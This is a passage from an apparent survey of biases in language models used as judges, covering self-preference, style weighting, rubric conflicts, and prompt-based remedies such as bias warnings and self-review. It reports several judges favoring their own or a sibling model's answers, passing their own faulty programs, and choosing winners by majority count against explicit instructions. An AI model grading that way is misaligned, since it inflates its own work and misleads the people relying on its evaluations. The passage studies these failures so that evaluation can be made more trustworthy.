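The family results give more evidence about the cause. Each judge in the clinical test had one sibling, a second model from the same company. On average, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average mixes a judge's own answers with its sibling's, but simple arithmetic can separate them. Let x be the advantage a judge gives its own answer, and y the advantage it gives its sibling's, both relative to judges from other families.

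- The family figure averages the two, so (x + y) / 2 = 1.27.
- The main figure compares a judge with seven others, one of which is the sibling, so x − y/7 = 1.22.

Solving gives x ≈ 1.4 and y ≈ 1.2, so on average judges favored a sibling model's answers nearly as much as their own. Shared writing habits and shared ideas about what makes a good medical answer can explain this more easily than judges recognizing their own text.

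Pombal and colleagues tested both early explanations on nine open models and found more support for recognition. The ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 when judges correctly identified their own programs and 0.72 when they didn't. Familiarity explained less, because the ratio was still 1.48 among the programs with the lowest perplexity. But these results don't establish that recognition causes the bias. A judge may guess that a program is its own because the program does what the judge would have done, and pass it for the same reason.

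### What a panel of judges achieves

A common remedy is to let several judges vote. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel of five judges from five families and took the majority verdict. On LiveCodeBench, this cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4.2 and for Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, where there was less to correct, none of the five changes was statistically clear.

The remaining 4.2 can't come from GPT-5's vote alone, because it had only one vote in five. At least two unrelated judges had to make the same mistake each time, which is further evidence that GPT-5's failures are hard to spot. Judges also share blind spots, since their mistakes coincided more often than chance would produce even on tests that every model's program failed. A panel can therefore outvote one judge's preference for itself, but it can't correct an error that most of its members make.

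A panel of judges can still distort a close ranking if it includes a model that wrote one of the answers. Averaged over all eight judges in the clinical test, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with a mean rank of 4.30, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 4.39. Without each model's vote on its own answers, they change places, with Sonnet at about 4.5 and Sol at about 4.7. Leaving out a model's vote on its own answers takes no extra work, though the family results suggest also leaving out the vote of the model's sibling from the same family.

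### How much is an artifact?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that many studies mistake confusion for self-preference. If a model can't answer a question, it probably can't judge answers to it either, and some of its votes will go to its own wrong answer by accident. Their control works like this:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's.
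2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the reference, and measure the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. Only this excess counts as self-preference.

The questions are equally hard for the judge, but in step 3 the judge has no answer of its own to favor. Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025). *Beyond the Surface* had used verdicts from other models to correct for quality.

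| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MATH500 | 40.8% | 42.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-4 | news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no self-preference or the reverse.

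A judge that chose at random would vote for its own wrong answer half the time without any bias, so much of the original figure was not evidence of a preference. This is a strong objection to studies that report how often judges back their own bad answers. But the 89.6% doesn't mean that nine-tenths of every published effect is false, because some studies already compare the judge's own answers with other models' answers.

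The early summarization result doesn't hold up. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for those of other models. The summaries substituted for GPT-4's came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better, even if they also lost to the reference. That could explain the lower rate, but it doesn't support the original claim.

Chen and colleagues' results partly hold up. On the math problems, only 2 of 11 judges kept a clear excess, and for one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, it is based on only 20 examples. On MMLU, 7 of the 11 kept one, mostly the larger models. The effect also remained for the largest Qwen models and Llama 3.3 70B when the replacement had the same wrong final answer as the judge's own, so that only the reasoning differed. In that comparison, it averaged 8 to 13 points across the three benchmarks.

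Having judges reason before giving a verdict, as Chen and colleagues proposed, looks less reliable. They found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. With the control in place, reasoning lowered Llama 3.3 70B's excess on MMLU from 23 to 10 points but raised Qwen2.5-14B's on math from −3 to 18. Pombal and colleagues also saw no reduction on IFEval when GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet used more reasoning.

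Nobody has run the control on the newer experiments, but their designs allow a rough check. Pombal and colleagues' ratio already has other models' failures in the denominator, and GPT-5's ratio remained far above 1 on tests that both programs failed. If GPT-5 had been confused about a test, it should have passed both programs. It may still have repeated in its judging the error it made in its own program, while the other program failed for a different reason. In that case, a blind spot would have inflated its score, rather than a preference for its own work.

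Confusion can't explain most of the self-preference in the clinical rankings. A confused judge ranks answers partly at random, which pulls every answer toward the middle of the list, at 4.5. That could explain the results for the two Qwen judges, whose own answers moved up from near the bottom. It can't explain the results for the other six, which all moved their own answers to a place above the middle, including three whose answers started above it. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers rose from 4.7 to 1.7, far too large a change for random ranking to produce.

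### Judges that favor other models

A broader test than the clinical one shows that not every judge favors itself. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equally good. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer regardless of which answer was shown first, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither was its own.

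Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

The baseline removes the effect of inconsistent verdicts, but it does not remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a baseline pair could be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. If LongCat writes in a style that most judges like, its score would be high even without any special preference for its own answers.

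A score near zero doesn't always mean a judge is impartial. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001 but chose almost entirely by position, picking the same answer in both orders in only about 1% of pairs.

### How much precise criteria help

Written criteria reduce self-preference somewhat. Pombal and colleagues gave judges the same IFEval criteria in several formats, and self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they marked one answer at a time. Marking each criterion separately was no better than asking for a single score, so the gain seems to come from removing the rival answer. Separate criteria may help more in direct comparisons. Yang and colleagues report that self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% when judges chose a winner on each of five qualities and the majority decided the overall winner.

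Ansari and colleagues found that using a rubric did not reduce self-preference. When they removed the five-part rubric for 100 questions, self-preference was 1.26 places, about the same as with it. This is a weak test because, even with the rubric, the judges could ignore their own scores when they ranked the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them above 94% of competing answers. Using a formula to turn the scores into a ranking would have prevented this, but it would not have corrected the generous scores that both Gemini judges gave their own answers.

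Precise wording isn't enough either. "The program passes this test" is as precise as a criterion can be, yet it produced the largest ratio. The judge has to work out the result by reading the program, and it can make the same mistake it made when writing the program. Even "no commas" leaves room for error if the judge doesn't check carefully. Criteria like these should be checked by running the test or counting the commas with a program. On HealthBench, where no program can do the grading, some judges still have a bias of a few points in either direction, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

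## From several written criteria to one verdict

Some guidelines, like the MT-Bench prompt, list several criteria but set no weights. A judge following one has to weigh the criteria itself, even if it ignores every cue and marks each criterion correctly. These weights are unwritten, but the criteria are all in the guideline, so it is harder to say when the weights are a fault.

### Style and the overall score

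Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues gave the first detailed account of this in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024). They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares a model's answer with one from GPT-4. They rewrote the judge's prompt around five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In a single reply, the judge compared the two answers on each criterion and then gave an overall verdict. They instructed the judge not to favor longer answers or let one criterion affect another, but they didn't assign weights to the criteria.

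Four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) graded answers from a range of models. Each model received an overall score and a score on each criterion. The table shows how closely each criterion's score tracked the overall score across models, averaged over the four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
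| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges reweight the criteria, favoring style and completeness and all but ignoring others.

The prompt defines "style" as varied vocabulary and sentence structure, creativity and a friendly tone, rather than headings and bullet points, and it treats unnecessary lists as a fault. As with level of detail in the MT-Bench prompt, only how much the judge rewards style is open to dispute.

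### Why 0.999 is not a weight

The correlations compare averages for whole models, which ranged from OPT-125M, a very small early language model, to versions of GPT-4. A model that writes coherent answers will beat OPT-125M on style, completeness and correctness. Across such a wide range of ability, most criteria will rise with the overall score, whatever weights the judge uses.

Single verdicts look much less orderly. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure called schematic adherence, which fits a judge's overall verdicts to its own scores on the k criteria:

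overall = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + βₖfₖ + error

Here f is the score on each criterion and β is its weight. The method also fits a version with squares and products of the scores, then keeps the better fit. The criterion scores explained between 10% of the variation (R² = 0.10) for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The paper attributes the unexplained variation to factors outside the rubric, though random noise would also lower R².

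Another problem is that the same judge gave all the scores in one reply. People who rate others on several traits tend to let a general impression color each rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for it in 12 judges that scored essays, by measuring the correlation that remained between their criterion scores after a statistical model had accounted for real differences in ability. The average was 0.26, about the same as for human raters with a strong halo. But this measure depends heavily on the calibration. The correlations for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

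With a halo effect, the judge's overall preference can come first, and the judge then scores the criteria to match it. Style is probably the vaguest of the five criteria and therefore the easiest to adjust, so a correlation of 0.999 might mean that the style score carries little information of its own.

Feuer and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on 12,000 verdicts by GPT-4o on the five criteria. This method looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain how several scores move together. Correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one factor (loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81), which the paper names "Quality". The full set of loadings implies that the verdicts on correctness and style correlated at about 0.8.

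The same loadings allow a rough test of the claim that judges ignore conciseness. Suppose a judge gave all five criteria exactly the same weight. Because of the way the criteria move together, its overall score would have these correlations:

| Criterion | Measured, across models | Expected from equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.82 |
| Completeness | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Correctness | 0.88 | 0.90 |
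| Safety | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 | 0.12 |

With equal weights, conciseness has a correlation of only 0.12 with the total. Concise answers tend to lose on completeness and style, so the other criteria mostly cancel its influence. The calculation uses single verdicts instead of model averages and gives every criterion the same spread, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, a low correlation doesn't show that the judge neglects conciseness. Equal weights would not make style correlate more strongly than correctness, so the gap between those two is better evidence of either reweighting or a halo effect.

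The paper reports that the pattern was stable across the four judges. Cao and colleagues fitted weights to individual verdicts and found that judges' weights differ a lot. Averaging over whole models would hide such differences.

### One false fact, fewer words, a rude tone

The second experiment avoids most of these problems. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their highest-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and altered every answer in the same way. GPT-4o-mini then judged the altered answers.

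| Alteration | Who made it | Loss in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | GPT-4o-mini | 8% |
| One false fact per answer | the researchers | 13% |
| Compression | GPT-4o-mini | 63% |
| Sarcasm | GPT-4o-mini | 96% |

The losses are relative to the original score, so a model that had won 40% of its comparisons would fall to about 35% with the false facts, 15% with compression and less than 2% with sarcasm.

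Unlike a correlation, this experiment can show what causes a verdict, because the experimenters know what they changed. They look only at the overall score, so a halo effect in the criterion scores can't distort the result. Rewriting answers in a sarcastic tone therefore caused the judge to reject answers it had accepted before.

The weights of the criteria are harder to infer from these losses, because the alterations differ in size. In the paper's example, the user wants a chatbot that answers questions from CSV and PDF files. The false fact is in one bullet point of a long answer, which now recommends formatting the data "inconsistently" "to facilitate easy querying". A reader might take this for a slip and correct it. The sarcastic version is insulting throughout, because the rewriting instruction was to be as rude as possible and annoy the reader. Under the guideline, the tone should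 be friendly, so the judge was right to deduct something. A fairer test would compare one rude sentence with one false one, or put an error in every paragraph.

The 13% also doesn't show how much weight the judge gives to correctness, because GPT-4o-mini may have missed many of the errors. Its prompt required a verdict on correctness each time. Comparing those verdicts before and after the change would separate the errors it missed from those it detected but did not penalize, but the paper reports only the overall loss.

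Compression removed content as well as words. Feuer and colleagues say the rewriting instructions forbade any change to factual claims, but the prompt for compression also told GPT-4o-mini to eliminate "helpful tips" and delete code comments. In the example, the compressed answer no longer explains which tool extracts plain text from a PDF and which extracts structured data. A judge whose criteria include completeness can justifiably mark that down, so the 63% reflects both the lost content and any effect of brevity itself.

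The evidence supports a narrower finding, that this judge penalizes a rude tone throughout an answer far more than one false claim in it. Feuer and colleagues object that sarcasm is a minor offense against helpfulness, while a wrong answer strongly violates honesty. Many people would agree, but the judge's prompt doesn't rank tone and truth, so the judge broke no instruction by giving tone more weight.

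### A rubric with two possible winners

To say that a judge has gone beyond its guideline, we have to know what the guideline determines. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one option.

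| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. The rubric allows either weighting, so neither answer wins until someone chooses the weights.

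In general, let x be +1 for a criterion on which only A passes, −1 for one on which only B passes, and 0 if they are equal. For a weighting w, A's lead is

lead = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The rubric supports a winner only if the same answer leads under every weighting it permits. In the example, the lead ranges from +0.40 to −0.40, so the rubric supports neither answer. If a rubric requires only that every criterion have some positive weight, an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on some criterion, the pair is a conflict.

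Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge picks a winner in a conflict without stating the assumption it needed to do so. The term describes only the judge's output, not its reasoning or intent.

The TradeoffBench benchmark uses simple tasks, such as deciding whether 66 or 11 is larger. A program checks each answer for correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In one pair of answers, both correctly choose 66. One includes both required supporting facts but exceeds the word limit, while the other is short but omits a fact.

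The main test removes reading errors by hiding the answers. The judge sees only a list of five results, such as "same, A only, same, B only, same". Its prompt tells it to withhold a verdict on conflicts and forbids weights, priorities and majority voting. Six open models took this test, answering without first reasoning through the problem. The 4,200 pairs included 1,345 conflicts.

| Judge | Picked a winner in a conflict | Picked the same answer after a swap |
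|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 5% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22% | 12% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 18% | 5% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10% | 8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 9% | 0% |

All six judges were right on every pair with a clear winner and every pair with equal results, so they could apply those parts of the rule, but they did not follow it when the criteria conflicted.

When the experimenters swapped the labels A and B, only 577 of the six judges' 2,233 choices of winner, about a quarter, stayed the same (last column). In 766 conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose the answer labeled A both times. Much of the failure to follow instructions in this test, which had no text to read, was therefore position bias.

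All 577 stable choices went to the answer that was better on more criteria, as in a majority vote, although the prompt forbade deciding that way. When each answer was better on the same number of criteria, no choice was stable. Mistral-Small-24B picked a winner only when the answer that was better on more criteria was also labeled A, so its choices seem to have depended on the majority and the label together.

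The list didn't name the criteria, so a judge could use only counts and had no information about whether its verdict traded accuracy for brevity. These results therefore don't show that the judges favor one quality over another.

### With a rule and without one

Reasoning almost eliminated the violations. Pan and colleagues tested three models with and without reasoning on every possible pattern of five results, in three notations. Without reasoning, the models picked a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 verdicts (21%) on pairs with conflicting results. With reasoning, they picked a winner in only 2, and they judged every pair without a conflict correctly.

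Without reasoning, the verdicts depended heavily on the notation. Qwen3-8B picked a winner in 79% of conflicts when the results were words in a list, in 28% when they were numbers and in 8% when they were in a table. The information was identical, which suggests the model was failing to apply the rule rather than consistently following its own.

A judge that reads the answers has to mark each criterion before it can combine the marks. When three reasoning judges read the answers under the same explicit rule, Qwen3-8B picked a winner in 84 of 400 conflict verdicts, Qwen3.8-27B in 31 and GPT-6.1 Sol in none.

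The experimenters then removed the rule. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol to compare the same answers on each criterion and give an overall assessment, and they allowed it to explain itself or to call a pair undetermined. It now picked a winner in 176 of the 400 verdicts (44%). Its own criterion marks showed a conflict every time, so it had not overlooked the conflicts. In 52 cases it stated the assumption behind its choice, such as that the answer that wins on a majority of criteria is better overall, and in 5 its wording was ambiguous. In the other 119, or 29.8% of all conflict verdicts, it stated no assumption.

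The judge's willingness to choose depended on the count:

| Criteria for one answer and for the other | Share of verdicts with a winner |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5% |
| 2 and 2 | 8% |
| 2 and 1 | 66% |
| 3 and 1 | 83% |
| 3 and 2 | 83% |
| 4 and 1 | 96% |

Whenever the counts were unequal, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the answer with the majority, which is the same rule that the small judges had followed against their instructions. It never did this when given an explicit rule, so its majority choices seem to come from the lack of a rule rather than a failure to follow one. The output format changed along with the instruction, however, so the two conditions are not a perfect match. The prompt also never asked the judge to state its assumptions, so the 29.8% measures how often a reader could not tell why one answer won, not how often the judge broke an instruction.

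Two further results suggest that judges pick a winner more often in everyday judging. When the six small judges were simply asked which answer was better overall, they picked a winner in 97% to 100% of 849 conflicts, although they could have declared a tie. GPT-6.1 Sol compared ordinary chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, with no rule for combining the three criteria. It found 37 conflicts and picked a winner in 36. It stated its assumption in 29 of these, far more often than on the artificial tasks, perhaps because it is easier to argue that truthfulness matters most than that a word limit does.

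When a judge decides by counting criteria, a quality gets more weight if the rubric divides it into more criteria. In the campus example, each answer is better on two criteria. If the rubric's author merges the first two into "covers the options and their cost", B wins by two to one, although the answers and the qualities being assessed are the same. A score equal to the share of criteria passed has the same property, but the author can see that formula and adjust it. When the judge counts without saying so, the author may not realize that splitting a criterion in two has doubled its influence.

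### Criteria that affect one another

A judge's mark on one criterion can also change depending on which other criteria the judge receives with it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a judge's marks when it received criteria one at a time with its marks when it received the whole list. When Qwen3-32B graded medical answers from HealthBench, the two sets of marks matched on every criterion for only 36% of answers. Repeat runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so chance explains little of the difference.

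The 36% figure makes individual marks look less stable than they were. They agreed 89% of the time. With eight to ten criteria per answer, scattered changes at that rate would leave between 30% and 38% of answers with no changed marks. Still, about one mark in nine depends on the surrounding criteria, which is enough to matter when a score decides between similar answers.

The study doesn't establish which marks are better. A judge that sees the whole list might avoid penalizing the same fault twice, or it might let a failure on one criterion lower its mark on the next. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges mark one criterion at a time in its main runs, partly out of concern about this halo effect. Marking separately removes the interference but requires more calls to the judge, and someone still has to combine the marks.

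The wording of a criterion matters too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict, from the text of the criterion alone, whether a judge would pass an answer. It did better than chance. By itself this proves little, because some criteria are easier to meet than others, and even a perfect judge would pass them more often.

Their follow-up tests are more informative. When they replaced an answer written to meet a criterion with one written to violate it, the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the judge reversed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A perfect judge might not reach 100% in the second test, because an answer that never mentions a drug would fail both "recommends the drug" and "recommends against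 the drug". The judge is also small and dated, and another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, so the results are more useful as a warning about weak judges than as an estimate for current ones.

Numbers in a rubric can have a similar effect. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the quality levels while keeping their definitions, then converted the scores back. The change affected every judge to some degree. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten reasoning models and found that detailed prompts made judges less lenient by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy. The added detail seems to have changed the types of errors the judges made more than the number of errors.

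### When the guideline does settle the winner

LLMBar, the benchmark on which Soumik tested five judges, was built around a single criterion, whether an answer follows the user's instruction, so judges don't have to weigh several criteria against each other. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark's 419 pairs, in each of which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. Experts who had not seen the labels agreed with each other on 94% of a sample.

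The 319 adversarial pairs give the wrong answer a superficial advantage. For many of them, the method was as follows:

1. Take an instruction and find a similar one that asks for something different.
2. Have a weaker model answer the original instruction.
3. Pair its answer with a more polished response to the other instruction.
4. Keep the pairs on which judges based on ChatGPT mostly chose wrongly, then check them by hand.

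GPT-4 chose correctly in 73.1% of the adversarial pairs when the prompt only asked for the better answer. Adding general rules, such as to "prioritize evaluating whether the output honestly executes the instruction", raised this to 80.8%. The best prompt also had GPT-4 first write its own answer and list of requirements, and it reached 82.8%. Experts agreed on 95% of a sample of these pairs.

The difference between the first two figures helps separate gaps in the written criteria from overrides of them. A request for the better answer doesn't rule out polish as a reason, so some of GPT-4's 27 errors per 100 may have come from how it interpreted "better". Once the rules gave priority to the instruction, 19 errors per 100 remained, which unstated weights can't explain. Either GPT-4 failed to detect that the polished answer missed the point, or it detected this and chose that answer anyway,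 which would be a full override.

With the rules in place, asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often leaned further toward the more attractive answer. Results on TradeoffBench were near-perfect, but they came from newer models with a built-in reasoning mode. Those models had to apply a logical rule to results already provided, whereas a judge in LLMBar has to find the failure itself.

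Preferring Markdown when two answers are equal and applying a majority rule that nobody has forbidden are both ways a judge fills gaps in its instructions. More precise instructions can fix both. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports an encouraging result from exams graded with a rubric that sets the points for each part of an answer. Small, cheap judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones and showed no sign of favoring long answers or their own model family. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less.

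Exams are a favorable case because they come with official answers, and nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from those answers. When the judge has to decide without an official answer whether a response meets a criterion, assigning fixed points determines only how much each criterion counts, so it would not have stopped GPT-5 from passing its own faulty programs.

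## Telling a judge to ignore a cue

When a cue sways a judge, the easiest remedy is to change the judge's prompt, which requires no training. The prompt can include a one-sentence instruction to ignore the cue, a more detailed explanation of the bias, a list of criteria to reason through before deciding, or an instruction to check the verdict afterwards. These changes help a lot with some cues and hardly at all with others, and a few of them strengthen a bias.

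### One sentence in every prompt

CALM's prompt uses the simplest kind of instruction, "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation," and has similar sentences about the order of the answers and the names of the assistants. Lukassen and colleagues included these sentences in every request, so their rerun also tests how well judges follow them. The table shows how many judges count as biased by each cue.

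| Cue | Does the prompt forbid it? | Language-model judges of 2026 | Typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | yes | 0 of 5 | 8 of 8 |
| Famous model name on the worse answer | yes | 0 of 5 | 3 of 8 |
| Padding on the better answer | yes | 5 of 5 | 3 of 8 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | no | 0 of 5 | 5 of 8 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | no | 5 of 5 | 7 of 8 |

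The two judges from 2024 received the same sentences and still followed the order of the answers.

The table shows no pattern of judges resisting the forbidden cues better than the others, which suggests that the sentences aren't very effective. The 2026 judges all react to padding, which the prompt tells them to ignore, but they resist a claimed majority, which it doesn't mention. Whether a judge resists a cue seems to depend more on the judge and the cue than on the prohibition.

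The sentences may still help, because the biases might be larger without them. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test this by sending the same prompts with one sentence deleted and comparing the two excesses, so the effect of the instruction itself is unknown. They conclude that experimenters should remove position bias by designing the request differently, for example by asking in both orders, since an instruction clearly isn't enough for typed decision models.

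### A warning that describes the bias

Yin and colleagues compared their standard prompt with prompts that warn about a specific bias. The standard prompt already says the judge "should avoid any potential bias", but invented citations still misled the judges. The warning about citations names authority bias, explains that fake references and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct, and adds, "Do NOT penalize an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure."

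The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer with the standard prompt, with a warning, and with self-review, in which the judge checks its own verdict for bias. Each figure is based on 500 pairs.

| Cue | Judge | Standard prompt | Bias warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Invented citations | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
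| Invented citations | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Length | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Formatting | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Formatting | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

The warning made each judge much more accurate in the citation test, closing a little over half of the gap with its accuracy in the confident-wording test.

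The warnings about length and formatting changed accuracy by about one point at most, in either direction. Accuracy on formatting was already so high that a warning could add little. There was more room for improvement on length, since Gemma got almost a quarter of those pairs wrong with or without the warning. The length warning probably did little because the test consists of math problems, and telling a judge that a long solution isn't necessarily correct helps only if the judge can work out which solution is correct. In the citation test, the judges mostly knew the facts already but gave the references too much weight, which a warning can change.

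Warnings about other cues had mixed effects. A warning about claimed majorities raised Gemma's accuracy from 90.2% to 95.8%, while the other two judges gained at most 1.5 points. A warning about order made gpt-oss and Gemma more consistent when the answers were swapped, by 3.9 and 2.7 points, but made Claude less consistent by 1.8 points. The prompt containing the order warning, as printed, also replaces the standard prompt's focus on factual correctness with broader criteria, so the warning may not be the only cause of these changes.

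The gains on citations probably overstate what a warning would do in ordinary use. According to the full warning, a casual or unsure answer may still be correct. In this test the correct answers were often the casual or unsure ones, so the warning nearly describes how the experimenters built the pairs. A developer writing a warning for real answers knows much less about what the good and bad ones will look like.

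### Having the judge check its own verdict

Self-review, which Yin and colleagues call self-debiasing, works in three steps:

1. The judge chooses an answer without explaining its choice.
2. The same model receives the question, both answers, the verdict and a description of one bias. It reasons about whether the verdict shows that bias and ends with yes or no.
3. The model receives this analysis and chooses again.

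Self-review improved on the standard prompt in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and cue. The exception was gpt-oss on answer order, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. A few of the improvements are too small to mean much. Claude's gain on confident wording, for example, is two answers out of 500, or 0.4 points, and two of the paper's figures for what appears to be the same condition differ by 0.8 points. But Gemma's rise from 76.4% to 91.6% on length is far too large to be noise.

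The extra reasoning may explain part of that rise. The judge gives its first verdict without an explanation, then writes out its reasoning in the second step, where it has a chance to work through the math. A useful control would be a second pass that asks the judge to check the answers without mentioning bias. Yin and colleagues didn't run this, but they tried a version with Claude that asked about "any systematic bias" without naming one. On length, this raised accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 4.6 when the prompt named length bias. So more reasoning alone doesn't explain Claude's gain, and a developer who doesn't know which bias to look for may get less out of self-review than the table suggests. The general prompt did as well as the specific one on order and emotional tone, but on citations it gained 2.0 points, compared with 5.6 for the specific one.

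For citations, self-review was less effective than the warning for all three judges, though only barely for gpt-oss. Of Claude's 106 wrong verdicts, the warning corrected 62 and self-review corrected 28. Self-review didn't make any correct verdicts wrong, so it did worse only because it left more errors uncorrected.

In its review, Claude usually recognized that the citation was fake but still concluded that the verdict was unbiased. In the item about Wakefield's paper on autism, Claude called the paper fraudulent but noted that the answer citing it "more directly answers the question as posed". It inferred that the judge had chosen that answer for its relevance rather than its authority, and kept that choice.

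The review prompt makes this outcome likely. The reviewing model has to determine why the judge chose an answer, rather than whether the answer is true, from a verdict with no explanation. It must also answer "no" in ambiguous cases. Almost any choice can be explained without the cue, so a model that follows these instructions carefully will answer "no" for many wrong verdicts. The warning avoids this problem because the judge reads it before choosing and doesn't have to infer a motive.

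The evidence suggests that Claude was not defending its own decision. When Yin and colleagues told Claude that the verdict came from a different model, the accuracy after review changed by at most 0.8 points on any of the seven biases.

Not every critic helps. Yin and colleagues also tried a small critic model trained specifically to detect bias in verdicts. With its feedback, all three judges became less consistent when the answers swapped places, and Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

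### Rubrics and written reasoning

Another approach is to structure the judge's decision without mentioning any bias. Soumik compared several such strategies on the five judges from the formatting experiment. The basic prompt asked for a verdict and a reason. The rubric prompt had the judge score both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then give a separate verdict. The reasoning prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The combined strategy used both the rubric and the analysis, asked for a verdict with the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

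This table shows how often each judge matched the human label on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

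The rubric alone made no clear difference. The judges' verdicts did not have to match their own scores, which limits a rubric's effect. Reasoning clearly helped only Claude. The combined strategy helped Claude, Flash and probably Llama. With it, Flash reached the highest agreement in the study, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

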